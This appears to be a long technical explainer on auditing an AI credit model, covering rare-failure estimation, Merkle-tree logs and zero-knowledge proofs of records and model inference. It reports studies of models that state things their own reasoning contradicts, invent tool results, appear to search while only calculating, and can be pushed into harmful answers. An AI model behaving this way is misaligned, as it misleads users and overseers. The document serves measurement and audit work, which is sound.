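Keeping the score secret until the lender has committed to its log would help in the first audit. After that, the lender could work out much of the score from the records the auditor selected and adjust its behaviour before the next audit.

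### Making a model fail more often

An auditor who can run the model can also look for failures that aren't in the log, by trying new inputs or even altering a copy of the model so that rare failures become common. These tests show what the model might do, but they don't identify the applicants it has already harmed.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

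Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model's internal calculations to make it less likely to refuse, collected answers from the copy, and weighted them to undo the change. For k answers x_1, …, x_k, the estimated probability of harm is:

(1/k) × the sum of h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, p is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q is the altered copy's probability.

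Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy gives the same answer once in ten. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 0.001. In 500 attempts the copy produces about 50 of them, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced none in 500 attempts. In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match ordinary sampling.

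The method works only if the copy can produce every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the copy's word probabilities with the original's. But the sample can still miss a kind of harm that the copy doesn't produce more often than the original, just as the lender's auditor will probably miss bad records outside the marked part. The method also requires access to the model's weights and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

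Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The comparison with ordinary sampling can't confirm figures that low, because it left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. An estimate for one wording is also a poor guide to another. For a question about spreading xenophobia, one model's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. After another model reworded the question, the estimate rose to 19%.

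Rare failures can also come from rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often such failures occur, using very small models that always gave their most likely next word or word fragment. They ran each model on 2^32 random inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure how often it produced particular outputs. They then chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them.

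Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these tests. It searched for inputs that made the chosen output more likely, then weighted them. But the methods often returned an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's main measure of error can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester in practice wouldn't know those probabilities. They also found that the search often failed to find any input that produced the rarest outputs. An auditor who trusted the resulting estimate of zero would wrongly conclude that the failure never happens.

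### Learning from near misses

Another approach is to break a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer over 1,000 words long, one in ten of those produces over 5,000, and one in ten of those over 20,000. The probability of an answer over 20,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each step, the method keeps the prompts that reached the threshold and changes them slightly to look for prompts that produce even longer answers.

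Eshra and colleagues tested ten models with public weights and two commercial ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 runs, and the tester needed only to send prompts and read the answers. The method works only on failures that come in degrees, with mild cases that lead towards severe ones, so it would be little use against a failure triggered only by typing an exact secret phrase.

The probabilities also apply only to the test prompts, which Eshra and colleagues built from random numbers. They warn that the figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use. The lender's auditor could run the approved model on invented applications and look for approvals with higher and higher repayments relative to income. This might reveal a weakness in the model, but not how many real applicants it affected between April and June.

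Other methods estimate the probability of an event without producing it. In one of Wu and Hilton's methods, the tester records the model's internal values on many inputs and splits each set of values into two parts. The tester then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would lead to the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, this could give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu found that this assumption tends to make rare outputs look more common than they are.

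Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the event into steps, like Eshra and colleagues', but works on the model's internal values. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than the older method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for grave failures might reasonably prefer that bias, despite the extra checks it causes, because an underestimate can leave people at risk.

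In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave across far more queries than they can test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test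 set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

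Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test sampled whole answers. In that test, the method predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct.

The forecast depends on the worst queries continuing the trend set by the ten worst in the test. If a separate fault causes the gravest failures, testing ordinary queries may not reveal it. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and they checked forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They believe the method would extend to billions of queries, but had no practical way to test that.

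### Rates measured in deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots can count rare events in their own logs, but the figures are uncertain even with huge samples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

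These are rates of difficult conversations, not of bad answers. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced bad answers by 65% to 80% in several areas related to mental health, but it didn't report how common they still were in everyday use. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of the answers were acceptable. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

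OpenAI gave no margin of error and warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improved. It had to accept some false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when real cases are this rare. The experts who rated the answers agreed 71% to 77% of the time on which were acceptable, and a larger sample wouldn't remove their disagreement.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give rates for the bad answers themselves. The team, at OpenAI, examined about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026 that used the model GPT-5.4. Another OpenAI model graded one answer in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including these:

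| Misbehaviour | Cases per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Stating something as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of using a tool | 206.8 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Giving unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |

The last rate is only about 26 cases in a sample of 700,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 100,000, about seven of the 26 cases would be false alarms. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

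Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list, and found none. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any new kind that occurred in more than 0.00286% of answers, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten would be 0.5%. They assumed that their automated search would find anything that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one earlier case, in which the search would have found the calculator trick before OpenAI released the model that introduced it.

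The researchers mainly wanted to predict such rates before release. They took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next answer, and graded the results. Across several releases, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no better than assuming each rate would stay unchanged from the previous model, though they were usually better for rates that changed substantially.

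OpenAI chose the sample, graded it and published the results, so outsiders have to trust it at every step. They can try a similar test with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. That may be accurate enough to tell common failures from uncommon ones, but outsiders can't use it to check the rates OpenAI reports from its logs.

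According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias, as the lender's auditor does with its risk score. They warn that this could still miss failures that come from a new model's abilities, if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use those abilities.

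## Opening a record or proving a fact about it

Suppose the draw picks the record at position 615,002. The applicant earns $61,000 a year, the loan costs $18,000 a year to repay, and the model's output was "approve". Repayments are 29.5% of income, so the record meets the lending limits, which forbid approvals above 40%. So far, the auditor has only the position and the Merkle root. The lender can open the whole record, open only the fields needed to check the limits, or prove in zero knowledge that the record passes.

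### Opening the whole record

The lender sends the record, its salt and the 20 hashes of the inclusion proof. The auditor checks them against the published root, then applies the lending limits to the figures in the record.

Reading the file also lets the auditor notice things the rule doesn't cover. For example, an applicant with repayments of $18,000 needs an income of at least $45,000. If dozens of sampled files list exactly the minimum income for the loan, somebody may be adjusting incomes to get loans approved. The auditor also has the applicant's name, so it can ask for a payslip.

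The drawback is that the auditor reads the finances of 300 people, though the lender can make sure it reads no more than that. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each logged event with a separate key, derived from a key for the whole batch. An auditor looking into three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't use them to work out the others. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can read every event in the batch.

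### Opening only some fields

If the lender commits to each field separately, it can open some fields and keep the rest closed. It computes:

field commitment = H(2, salt, field name, value)

leaf hash = H(0, all field commitments in a fixed order)

Each field has its own salt, and the prefix 2 keeps field commitments distinct from leaves and inner nodes. Each commitment also includes the field name, so the lender can't present the repayments as the income.

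Suppose each record has eight fields: reference number, name, income, repayments, missed payments, answer, model version and time. To show that the approval met the limits, the lender opens the income, the repayments and the answer, and sends only the commitments for the other five fields. The auditor hashes the three opened fields, adds the five commitments, computes the leaf hash and continues up to the root. Besides the three values, the lender sends three salts, five commitments and the usual 20 hashes, which total 896 bytes.

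The lender has to choose this structure before it fixes the log. It can't later open only part of a field, or prove that an income is above $45,000 without revealing that it is $61,000. The auditor should also agree to the list of fields in advance. Otherwise, the lender could log two incomes for each applicant, "stated" and "verified", and open whichever one passes.

Hiding the name doesn't make the applicant anonymous. An auditor who knows someone with an income of $61,000 and a loan of that size may recognise the record. Two auditors can also combine what they have seen. If one receives the income and the other the missed payments, they can match both to the same person because they hold the same commitments to the unopened fields. Digital identity wallets have a related problem, in which the linking involves the organisation that issued the credential. In the slides *libZK*, Frigo, shelat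 and colleagues (2026) quote the claim that formats based on salted hashes can't fully prevent that kind of linking and that zero-knowledge proofs are "the only viable mitigation".

### Turning the rule into arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can keep all the figures private. The public statement would be that the record at position 615,002 under this root has the answer "approve" and that its repayments are at most 40% of its income. The private witness consists of the record, its salt and the 20 hashes.

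The statement being proved has to include the record's position. If the lender only had to prove that some record under the root passes, it could substitute a clean record whenever the draw picked a bad one, and could even use the same clean record 300 times. Systems that let people prove they belong to a group often hide the position because it would identify them, but hiding it in a spot-check would defeat the random draw.

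*Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026), a draft specification from Google, describes one proof system in full. The rule becomes an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications that outputs only zeros if the inputs obey the rule. The numbers come from a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The simplest kind wraps round at a prime. Modulo 97, for instance, 96 + 1 is 0, and −10 is the same as 87.

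Let i be the income and r the repayments, both in thousands of dollars, and let a be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "denied". The lending rule for approvals then becomes these constraints:

- a − 1 = 0
- 2i − 5r = b0 + 2b1 + 4b2 + 8b3 + 16b4 + 32b5
- b × (b − 1) = 0 for each of the six values b0 to b5

The last constraint forces each b to be 0 or 1, so the six of them form a binary number between 0 and 63. Numbers that wrap round have no natural order, so the circuit checks that 2i is at least 5r by requiring 2i − 5r to equal this binary number. For the sampled record, 2 × 61 − 5 × 18 is 32, so the lender sets b5 to 1 and the rest to 0. If the income were $40,000, the difference would be −10, which wraps round to 87 and is too large for six binary digits.

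A field of 97 numbers is too small to be safe. An applicant with no income and repayments of $19,000 gives −95, which wraps round to 2 and passes. A real circuit uses a prime dozens of digits long and limits the income and repayments to ranges where the result can't wrap round.

The circuit must also repeat the hashing, from the record and its salt up through 20 levels to the published root. This takes far more constraints than the lending rule does.

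### Testing the constraints with random challenges

The lender first commits to the witness, so that it can't adjust the witness to suit later questions. Suppose it has cheated, and two constraints that should equal zero come out as 5 and −5. A plain sum would be zero and hide the problem, so the auditor picks a random weight for each constraint after the lender has committed. With weights of 3 and 8, the total is 15 − 40 = −25 instead of zero. The total is always zero if every constraint holds, but if any constraint fails, only one choice of weights in 97 makes it zero.

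The auditor can't calculate this total itself because it doesn't have the witness. The sum-check protocol, devised by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, lets the lender prove the value of a large sum. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) argues that the fastest proof systems get their speed from this protocol.

The protocol deals with the sum of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. Take g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y, modulo 97. Its four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the sum is 11. The lender claims this total, and the two sides proceed as follows:

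1. The lender adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives 5X + 3, which it sends to the auditor.
2. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 for X, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11. It then picks a random challenge, 10, and calculates 5 × 10 + 3 = 53.
3. The lender now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 53. It sends g(10, Y), which is 20 + 13Y.
4. The auditor puts in 0 and 1 for Y, gets 20 and 33, and confirms that they add up to 53. It picks another random challenge, 7, and calculates 20 + 13 × 7 = 111, or 14 modulo 97.
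5. The auditor calculates g(10, 7) itself. This is 20 + 70 + 21 = 111, which is also 14, so it accepts.

Suppose the lender claims a total of 12. The honest first message, 5X + 3, would fail the auditor's first check, so the lender has to send a different line, such as 6X + 3. Two different lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at 0. Unless the auditor picks 0, the lender must defend a new false claim. If the auditor picks 10 as the challenge, the lender must show that the next two values add up to 63, when they add up to 53. The lender might send 20 + 23Y, which passes the check at 0 and 1. If the next challenge is 7, this line gives 84, but g(10, 7) is 14, so the auditor rejects the claim.

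The lie goes undetected only if one of the two challenges hits the single point where the lender's false line meets the true one. The chance of that is about 2 in 97, or 2%. A larger field makes this much less likely. For a polynomial in 20 variables, with degree 2 in each, the chance is at most 40 divided by the size of the field. Longfellow can use a field with 2^128 elements, which makes that limit about 1 in 10^37.

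In the small example, the auditor would have done less work by adding up the four values. With 20 variables, the sum has 1,048,576 terms, but the auditor needs only 20 rounds of simple checks and the value of g at one point. According to a guide from ZKProof (2020), a group that promotes standards for these proofs, the prover does only a constant multiple of the work needed to compute the sum directly.

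Longfellow arranges its circuit in layers, where each number comes from products of numbers in the layer before. One sum-check turns a claim about the circuit's output into claims about the layer that produced it. Further sum-checks work back layer by layer until only claims about the circuit's inputs remain. The auditor already has the public inputs, and the lender has committed to the private ones.

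### Hiding the witness

Sum-check does not hide private data by itself. Suppose the polynomial is ax + xy + by, where a and b are secret figures from the loan record. The lender's first message is (2a + 1)X + b. An auditor who receives 5X + 3 can work out that a is 2 and b is 3.

Longfellow masks the messages with a one-time pad, a list of random numbers that the lender uses once. The lender commits to the pad together with the private inputs, then subtracts a pad number from each number it sends. With pad numbers of 60 and 81, the 5 and the 3 become 42 and 19. Longfellow sends values of the polynomial instead of its coefficients, but masks them the same way. Every pair of masked numbers was equally likely, so no one can learn anything about a and b from 42 and 19.

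The auditor can no longer check directly that the first message adds up to 11, but it can work out what the pad would have to satisfy. For a line mX + c, the values at 0 and 1 add up to m + 2c. Here m is 42 plus the first pad number, and c is 19 plus the second, so the check becomes:

first pad number + 2 × second pad number = 28 (modulo 97)

The lender's pad numbers satisfy this equation, since 60 + 162 = 222, which is 28 modulo 97. The later checks become similar equations, and the last ones also involve the private inputs. The auditor ends up with a list of short equations about numbers the lender has committed to but not shown.

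A second proof system, Ligero, proves these equations. It arranges the committed numbers in rows, adds some random numbers to each row and extends the row with further points on the curve through them. Suppose a row holds the random number 30 at position 0 and a secret, 52, at position 1. Modulo 97, the line through them continues with 74, 96 and 21. The lender hashes each column of the extended part, and the Merkle root of those hashes is the lender's commitment. The auditor then asks to see a few columns chosen at random.

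If the auditor opens position 3, it sees 96. That fits a secret of 52, but it also fits a secret of 53 with a random number of 80, and any other possible secret with some random number. A real row contains as many random numbers as the auditor will open columns, so the opened columns never determine the secrets. The auditor can still use them to catch cheating, because changing a single number in a row changes nearly all of its extension. The lender has to answer the auditor's questions with combinations of whole rows, and wrong answers almost certainly won't match some of the opened columns.

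*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner, 2017) also presents algebraic methods for hiding sum-check's own messages while keeping the protocol's structure intact.

### Replacing the auditor's challenges with a hash

So far the auditor has had to send challenges during the proof. With the Fiat-Shamir method, the lender instead computes each challenge by hashing everything it has sent up to that point. In the example, the lender would hash the statement, its commitment and its first message, convert the result into a number from 0 to 96, and use that number as the first challenge. It would then repeat the process for the next challenge. The auditor receives all the messages at once and recomputes the hashes.

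The lender can't tailor a message to its challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge. But it can try many messages in private until it gets a lucky challenge, just as it could try many salts to steer a sample computed from the Merkle root. This would take about 50 attempts modulo 97, but around 10^37 if each attempt had a 1 in 10^37 chance of success.

The *Benchmarks Report*, a 2026 comparison of 15 proof systems, found six with 96 to 100 bits of security instead of the usual 128. Breaking them would take at least about 2^96 attempts, which is still far out of reach.

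Frigo and shelat acknowledge that Fiat-Shamir assumes the hash behaves like a source of random numbers. One known attack uses a circuit that computes the challenge hash itself, so its output can depend on the challenge. To prevent this, Longfellow pads the data it hashes with a string of zeros as long as the circuit, which should leave the circuit with too few gates to compute the hash. The precaution is relevant to the lender because its circuit consists mostly of hashing.

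An interactive proof convinces only the auditor who chose the challenges, because anyone else might suspect that the two sides arranged them beforehand. If a hash determines the challenges instead, a journalist or a court can check the same proof years later. Luck and colleagues assume for simplicity that the auditor follows the rules, but they note that a suitable non-interactive proof also protects the lender's secrets from a dishonest auditor, who can no longer send specially chosen challenges.

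### Why hashing costs so much inside a proof

SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks. Each step up the tree hashes two 32-byte hashes and a prefix, which takes two blocks, so the 20 steps take 40 blocks. An ordinary computer core can do this outside a zero-knowledge proof in about six millionths of a second.

The same work is much harder inside a proof. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, while most proof systems add and multiply numbers in a large field. The circuit has to split each number into bits, as it did for the one comparison in the lending rule, and apply constraints to all of them. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that one block takes tens of thousands of constraints. At 20,000 per block, the lender's path would need 800,000 constraints.

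Cryptographers have designed hash functions that avoid this. Poseidon, the most widely used, consists only of field additions and multiplications, as *ZKPU* (2026) explains. In *ShadowPath* (2026), which describes a way to check privately whether a credential is still valid, a path of 50 Poseidon hashes took 15,303 constraints, or about 306 per level. At that rate, the lender's 20 levels would take around 6,100, less than a hundredth of the figure for SHA-256.

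*Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) gives timings for a complete membership proof, which bidders use to show that they are on a list of eligible people without revealing which entry is theirs. With Poseidon and a proof system called Groth16, a proof took 73 milliseconds for a list of 2^16 people and 103 milliseconds for 2^24. The lender's log of 2^20 records is between these sizes, so proving the paths for 300 records should take about half a minute. Checking each proof took one millisecond, more than a hundred times as long as checking a path openly. For a single record, a zero-knowledge proof therefore protects the applicant's privacy but doesn't save the auditor any work.

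The *Benchmarks Report* gives a rough idea of the time and memory needed for a proof with SHA-256. On a 2020-era Apple M1 computer, the systems hashed a 2,048-byte message, which is 33 blocks and so slightly less work than the lender's path. The fastest, Binius, produced a proof in 103 milliseconds. Two others took just over half a second, and one of those needed 7 gigabytes of memory.

The system must also hide the witness, however fast it is, and seven of the 15 prove that a computation is correct without doing so. Only two combined zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers. One of these, Ligetron, took about 50 times as long as Binius and produced a proof of 7.19 megabytes. At that rate, 300 records would take about 26 minutes and produce 2.2 gigabytes of proofs, which a bank could easily handle once a quarter.

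Newer systems handle ordinary hash functions much faster. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) works directly with bits instead of large numbers, and proves 42,000 SHA-256 blocks per second on one laptop processor core. At that speed, the paths for all 300 records would take 0.3 seconds. Rothblum estimates that proving the hashes takes about 170 times as long as computing them. But Flock is fast only for large batches of identical calculations, and Rothblum doesn't recommend the prototype for production use. The lender would also need to confirm that the version it used hides the witness, and would still have to prove the lending rule.

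### Choosing the hash before the log exists

The lender must choose its hash function before it publishes the first root. Zero-knowledge proofs require less computation with Poseidon, but Poseidon dates only from 2019, while researchers have studied SHA-256 and the rest of the SHA-2 family since 2001. If somebody found a way to create two records with the same Poseidon hash, the lender could swap one for the other, even in an audit that opened records in full.

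Rothblum objects that attackers have repeatedly exploited the algebraic structure of such hash functions, and that each one is efficient only in proof systems built on the same field. A lender that later changed its proof system could lose that efficiency.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, spent years preparing to use Poseidon. In August 2026, according to Ivezic, foundation researcher Justin Drake announced a switch to a conventional hash function for the blockchain's base layer. Nobody had published a practical attack on Poseidon's recommended settings, but estimates of how hard an attack would be remained unsettled, and systems such as Flock had removed much of the need for Poseidon. In November, the foundation's researchers chose a hash function that builds on one Ethereum already uses, as Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one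 hash 'to rule them all'*.

A log that must remain reliable for years should probably use SHA-256 too. The 26 minutes of proving time are acceptable because the root then depends on a well-tested function, and the lender can switch to a faster proof system later without changing the log.

The Groth16 proof system produces proofs only about a kilobyte long, but it needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates its parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the lender mustn't run the setup alone. Groth16 also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Longfellow needs no trusted setup and relies only on hash functions, but it is still a draft.

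Such assumptions can fail while a system is in use. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash could be attacked with today's computers, and urged users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). If the lender's proof system became vulnerable in the same way, the lender could produce new proofs with another system, provided it had kept the records and the hash behind its root was still secure.

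### What each method can establish

A zero-knowledge proof still needs the Merkle tree. Without a published root, the lender could prove only that it knows of some record with a high enough income and the answer "approve", and it could have invented that record. The proof is useful because its circuit also checks that the record is included under a root the lender published before the draw. The auditor must check the proof against its own copy of that root, not one supplied with the proof.

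A mistyped income would also pass this check, and the auditor would have no name or figure to investigate. This is a good reason to open a few of the sampled records in full, with the applicants' consent where the law requires it, even if the lender proves the rest in zero knowledge.

When a sampled record breaks the limits, the lender can't produce a valid proof that it passes. The auditor then counts the record as a failure, as it does when the lender won't open a record, but doesn't learn why it failed.

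Scaramuzza and colleagues compared full zero-knowledge audits with less resource-intensive methods and concluded that full audits make most sense on demand, not as continuous checks on every decision. A quarterly check of 300 records fits that use. The table's figures are for one record in a log of 2^20 records.

| | Whole record with inclusion proof | Some fields opened | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
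| What it shows | This exact record is in the log at this position | These exact fields belong to the record at this position | The record at this position obeys the stated rule |
| What leaks | Everything in the record | The opened values, plus commitments that let auditors link their pieces | That the record passes, and whatever follows from the rule |
| Lender's work | Looking up the record and 20 hashes | The same, plus a commitment for every field when logging | From about a tenth of a second to several seconds of computing |
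| Auditor's work | Microseconds of hashing, plus reading the record | Microseconds of hashing, plus applying the rule | About a millisecond with Groth16, often longer with other systems |
| Assumptions | Secure hash; root published before the draw | The same, plus a separate salt for each field and an agreed list of fields | The same as for a whole record, plus a sound proof system, a correct circuit and, for some systems, an honest setup |
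| Is the record unaltered? | Yes, since the root was published | Yes, since the root was published | Yes, since the root was published |
| Did the committed model give this answer? | Only if the auditor can rerun the model | No, unless the opened fields include the full input and the auditor can rerun the model | Yes, if the circuit also runs the model |
| Does the log meet the standard? | An estimate, from a random sample | An estimate, if the opened fields are enough to apply the rule | An estimate from a sample, or an exact answer if the proof covers every record |
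| Was the decision right? | Only with outside evidence, such as a payslip | Only with outside evidence and enough fields to find it | No, unless outside evidence is part of what the lender proves |

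## Checking that the committed model gave the logged answer

Suppose the lender has opened record 615,002, or proved that the record obeys the lending limits. The auditor still doesn't know whether model version 3.1, whose weights the lender committed to on 31 March, answers "approve" for that application. To find out, somebody has to run the committed model on the logged input, and the auditor needs a reason to trust the result without seeing the weights.

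A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed model, given the input in record 615,002, outputs the logged answer. That claim is the public statement, and the private witness consists of the record, the weights and every intermediate number in the calculation. A valid proof does not show that the lender used the model at the time, so the record would still pass if an employee had typed in the same answer by hand.

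### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, so the lender first has to convert the weights to whole numbers.

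Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.37 for income and −0.82 for repayments, both in thousands of dollars. For record 615,002, it calculates 0.37 × 61 − 0.82 × 18 = 7.81. If the lender multiplies the weights by 100 to get the integers 37 and −82, the result becomes 781. Each further layer would multiply the scale by another 100, so the integer model divides by 100 and rounds after every layer, which gives 8 here. The circuit has to check this rounding too, because otherwise the lender could round each number in whichever direction suited it. It checks that 781 equals 100 × 8 − 19 and that the remainder, −19, lies between −50 and 49.

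The numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast proof system whose field has about 2.1 billion elements. A neuron with 32,768 inputs of 8 bits each can already produce a sum of about 500 million, so the circuit limits the size of the numbers at every step.

A layer has many neurons, and the lender can prove many applications at once, so most of the work consists of multiplying matrices. Take two applicants with two inputs each, and a layer of two neurons:

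```
inputs      weights     results
1  2        5  6        19  22
3  4        7  8        43  50
```

The 19, for instance, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. To check all four results at once, the auditor picks random multipliers, say 2 and 3 for the rows and 1 and 4 for the columns:

- Combining the results gives 2×1×19 + 2×4×22 + 3×1×43 + 3×4×50 = 943.
- Combining the rows of inputs gives 2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 16).
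- Combining the columns of weights gives 1 × (5, 7) + 4 × (6, 8) = (29, 39).
- Multiplying these two lists gives 11 × 29 + 16 × 39 = 943, which matches.

If the lender had changed the 50 to 51, the first total would be 955. In a large layer, the last step adds up thousands of products, and the sum-check protocol reduces that sum to one claim about the inputs and one about the weights. The lender proves the claim about the weights using its commitment, so the auditor never needs the matrix. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the prover's work for this step grows only in proportion to the number of entries in the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but each matrix has only about 17 million entries.

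Non-linear functions are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so the lender looks up their values in a public table. For the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, a small table might hold the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The lender has to prove that every pair it used is in the table. The auditor picks a random number, say 10, and merges each pair (x, y) into x + 10y, so the table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. The lender then proves this equation at a random value of X:

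sum of 1/(X − v) over all lookups v = sum of m/(X − t) over all table entries t

Here m is the number of times the lender says it used entry t. If it looked up (2, 2) twice and (−1, 0) once, both sides equal 2/(X − 22) + 1/(X + 1). A false pair such as (−1, 1) merges into 9, which isn't in the table. It adds 1/(X − 9) to the left side, and no choice of counts can make the right side equal to the left, except at a few unlucky values of X.

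This check fails if there are too many lookups. In a field of p elements, p copies of any fraction add up to zero, so a false pair that the lender used p times would vanish from the equation. Running Solberg's system on 16,384 tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 700 billion lookups, far more than the field has elements. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion and checks each group against its own counts.

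Larger tables make the approximation more accurate. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) used tables with 65,536 entries for the functions in language models. These tables changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

### What a full proof costs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 zero-knowledge system, on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. zkLLM's developers report that the proof is only 183 kilobytes.

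By November 2026, full proofs had become much faster. Solberg's system proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. The proof cost 6.4 cents at cloud prices. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Per weight and token, the system was 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it used newer hardware.

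But these proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. The auditor also has to know the prompt, which in the lender's case would contain the application. A proof is 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg recommends the system for auditing models whose weights are already public.

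FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, a data-centre processor, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second when processing 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, or about nine seconds per passage. The proof for each request is 18.8 megabytes.

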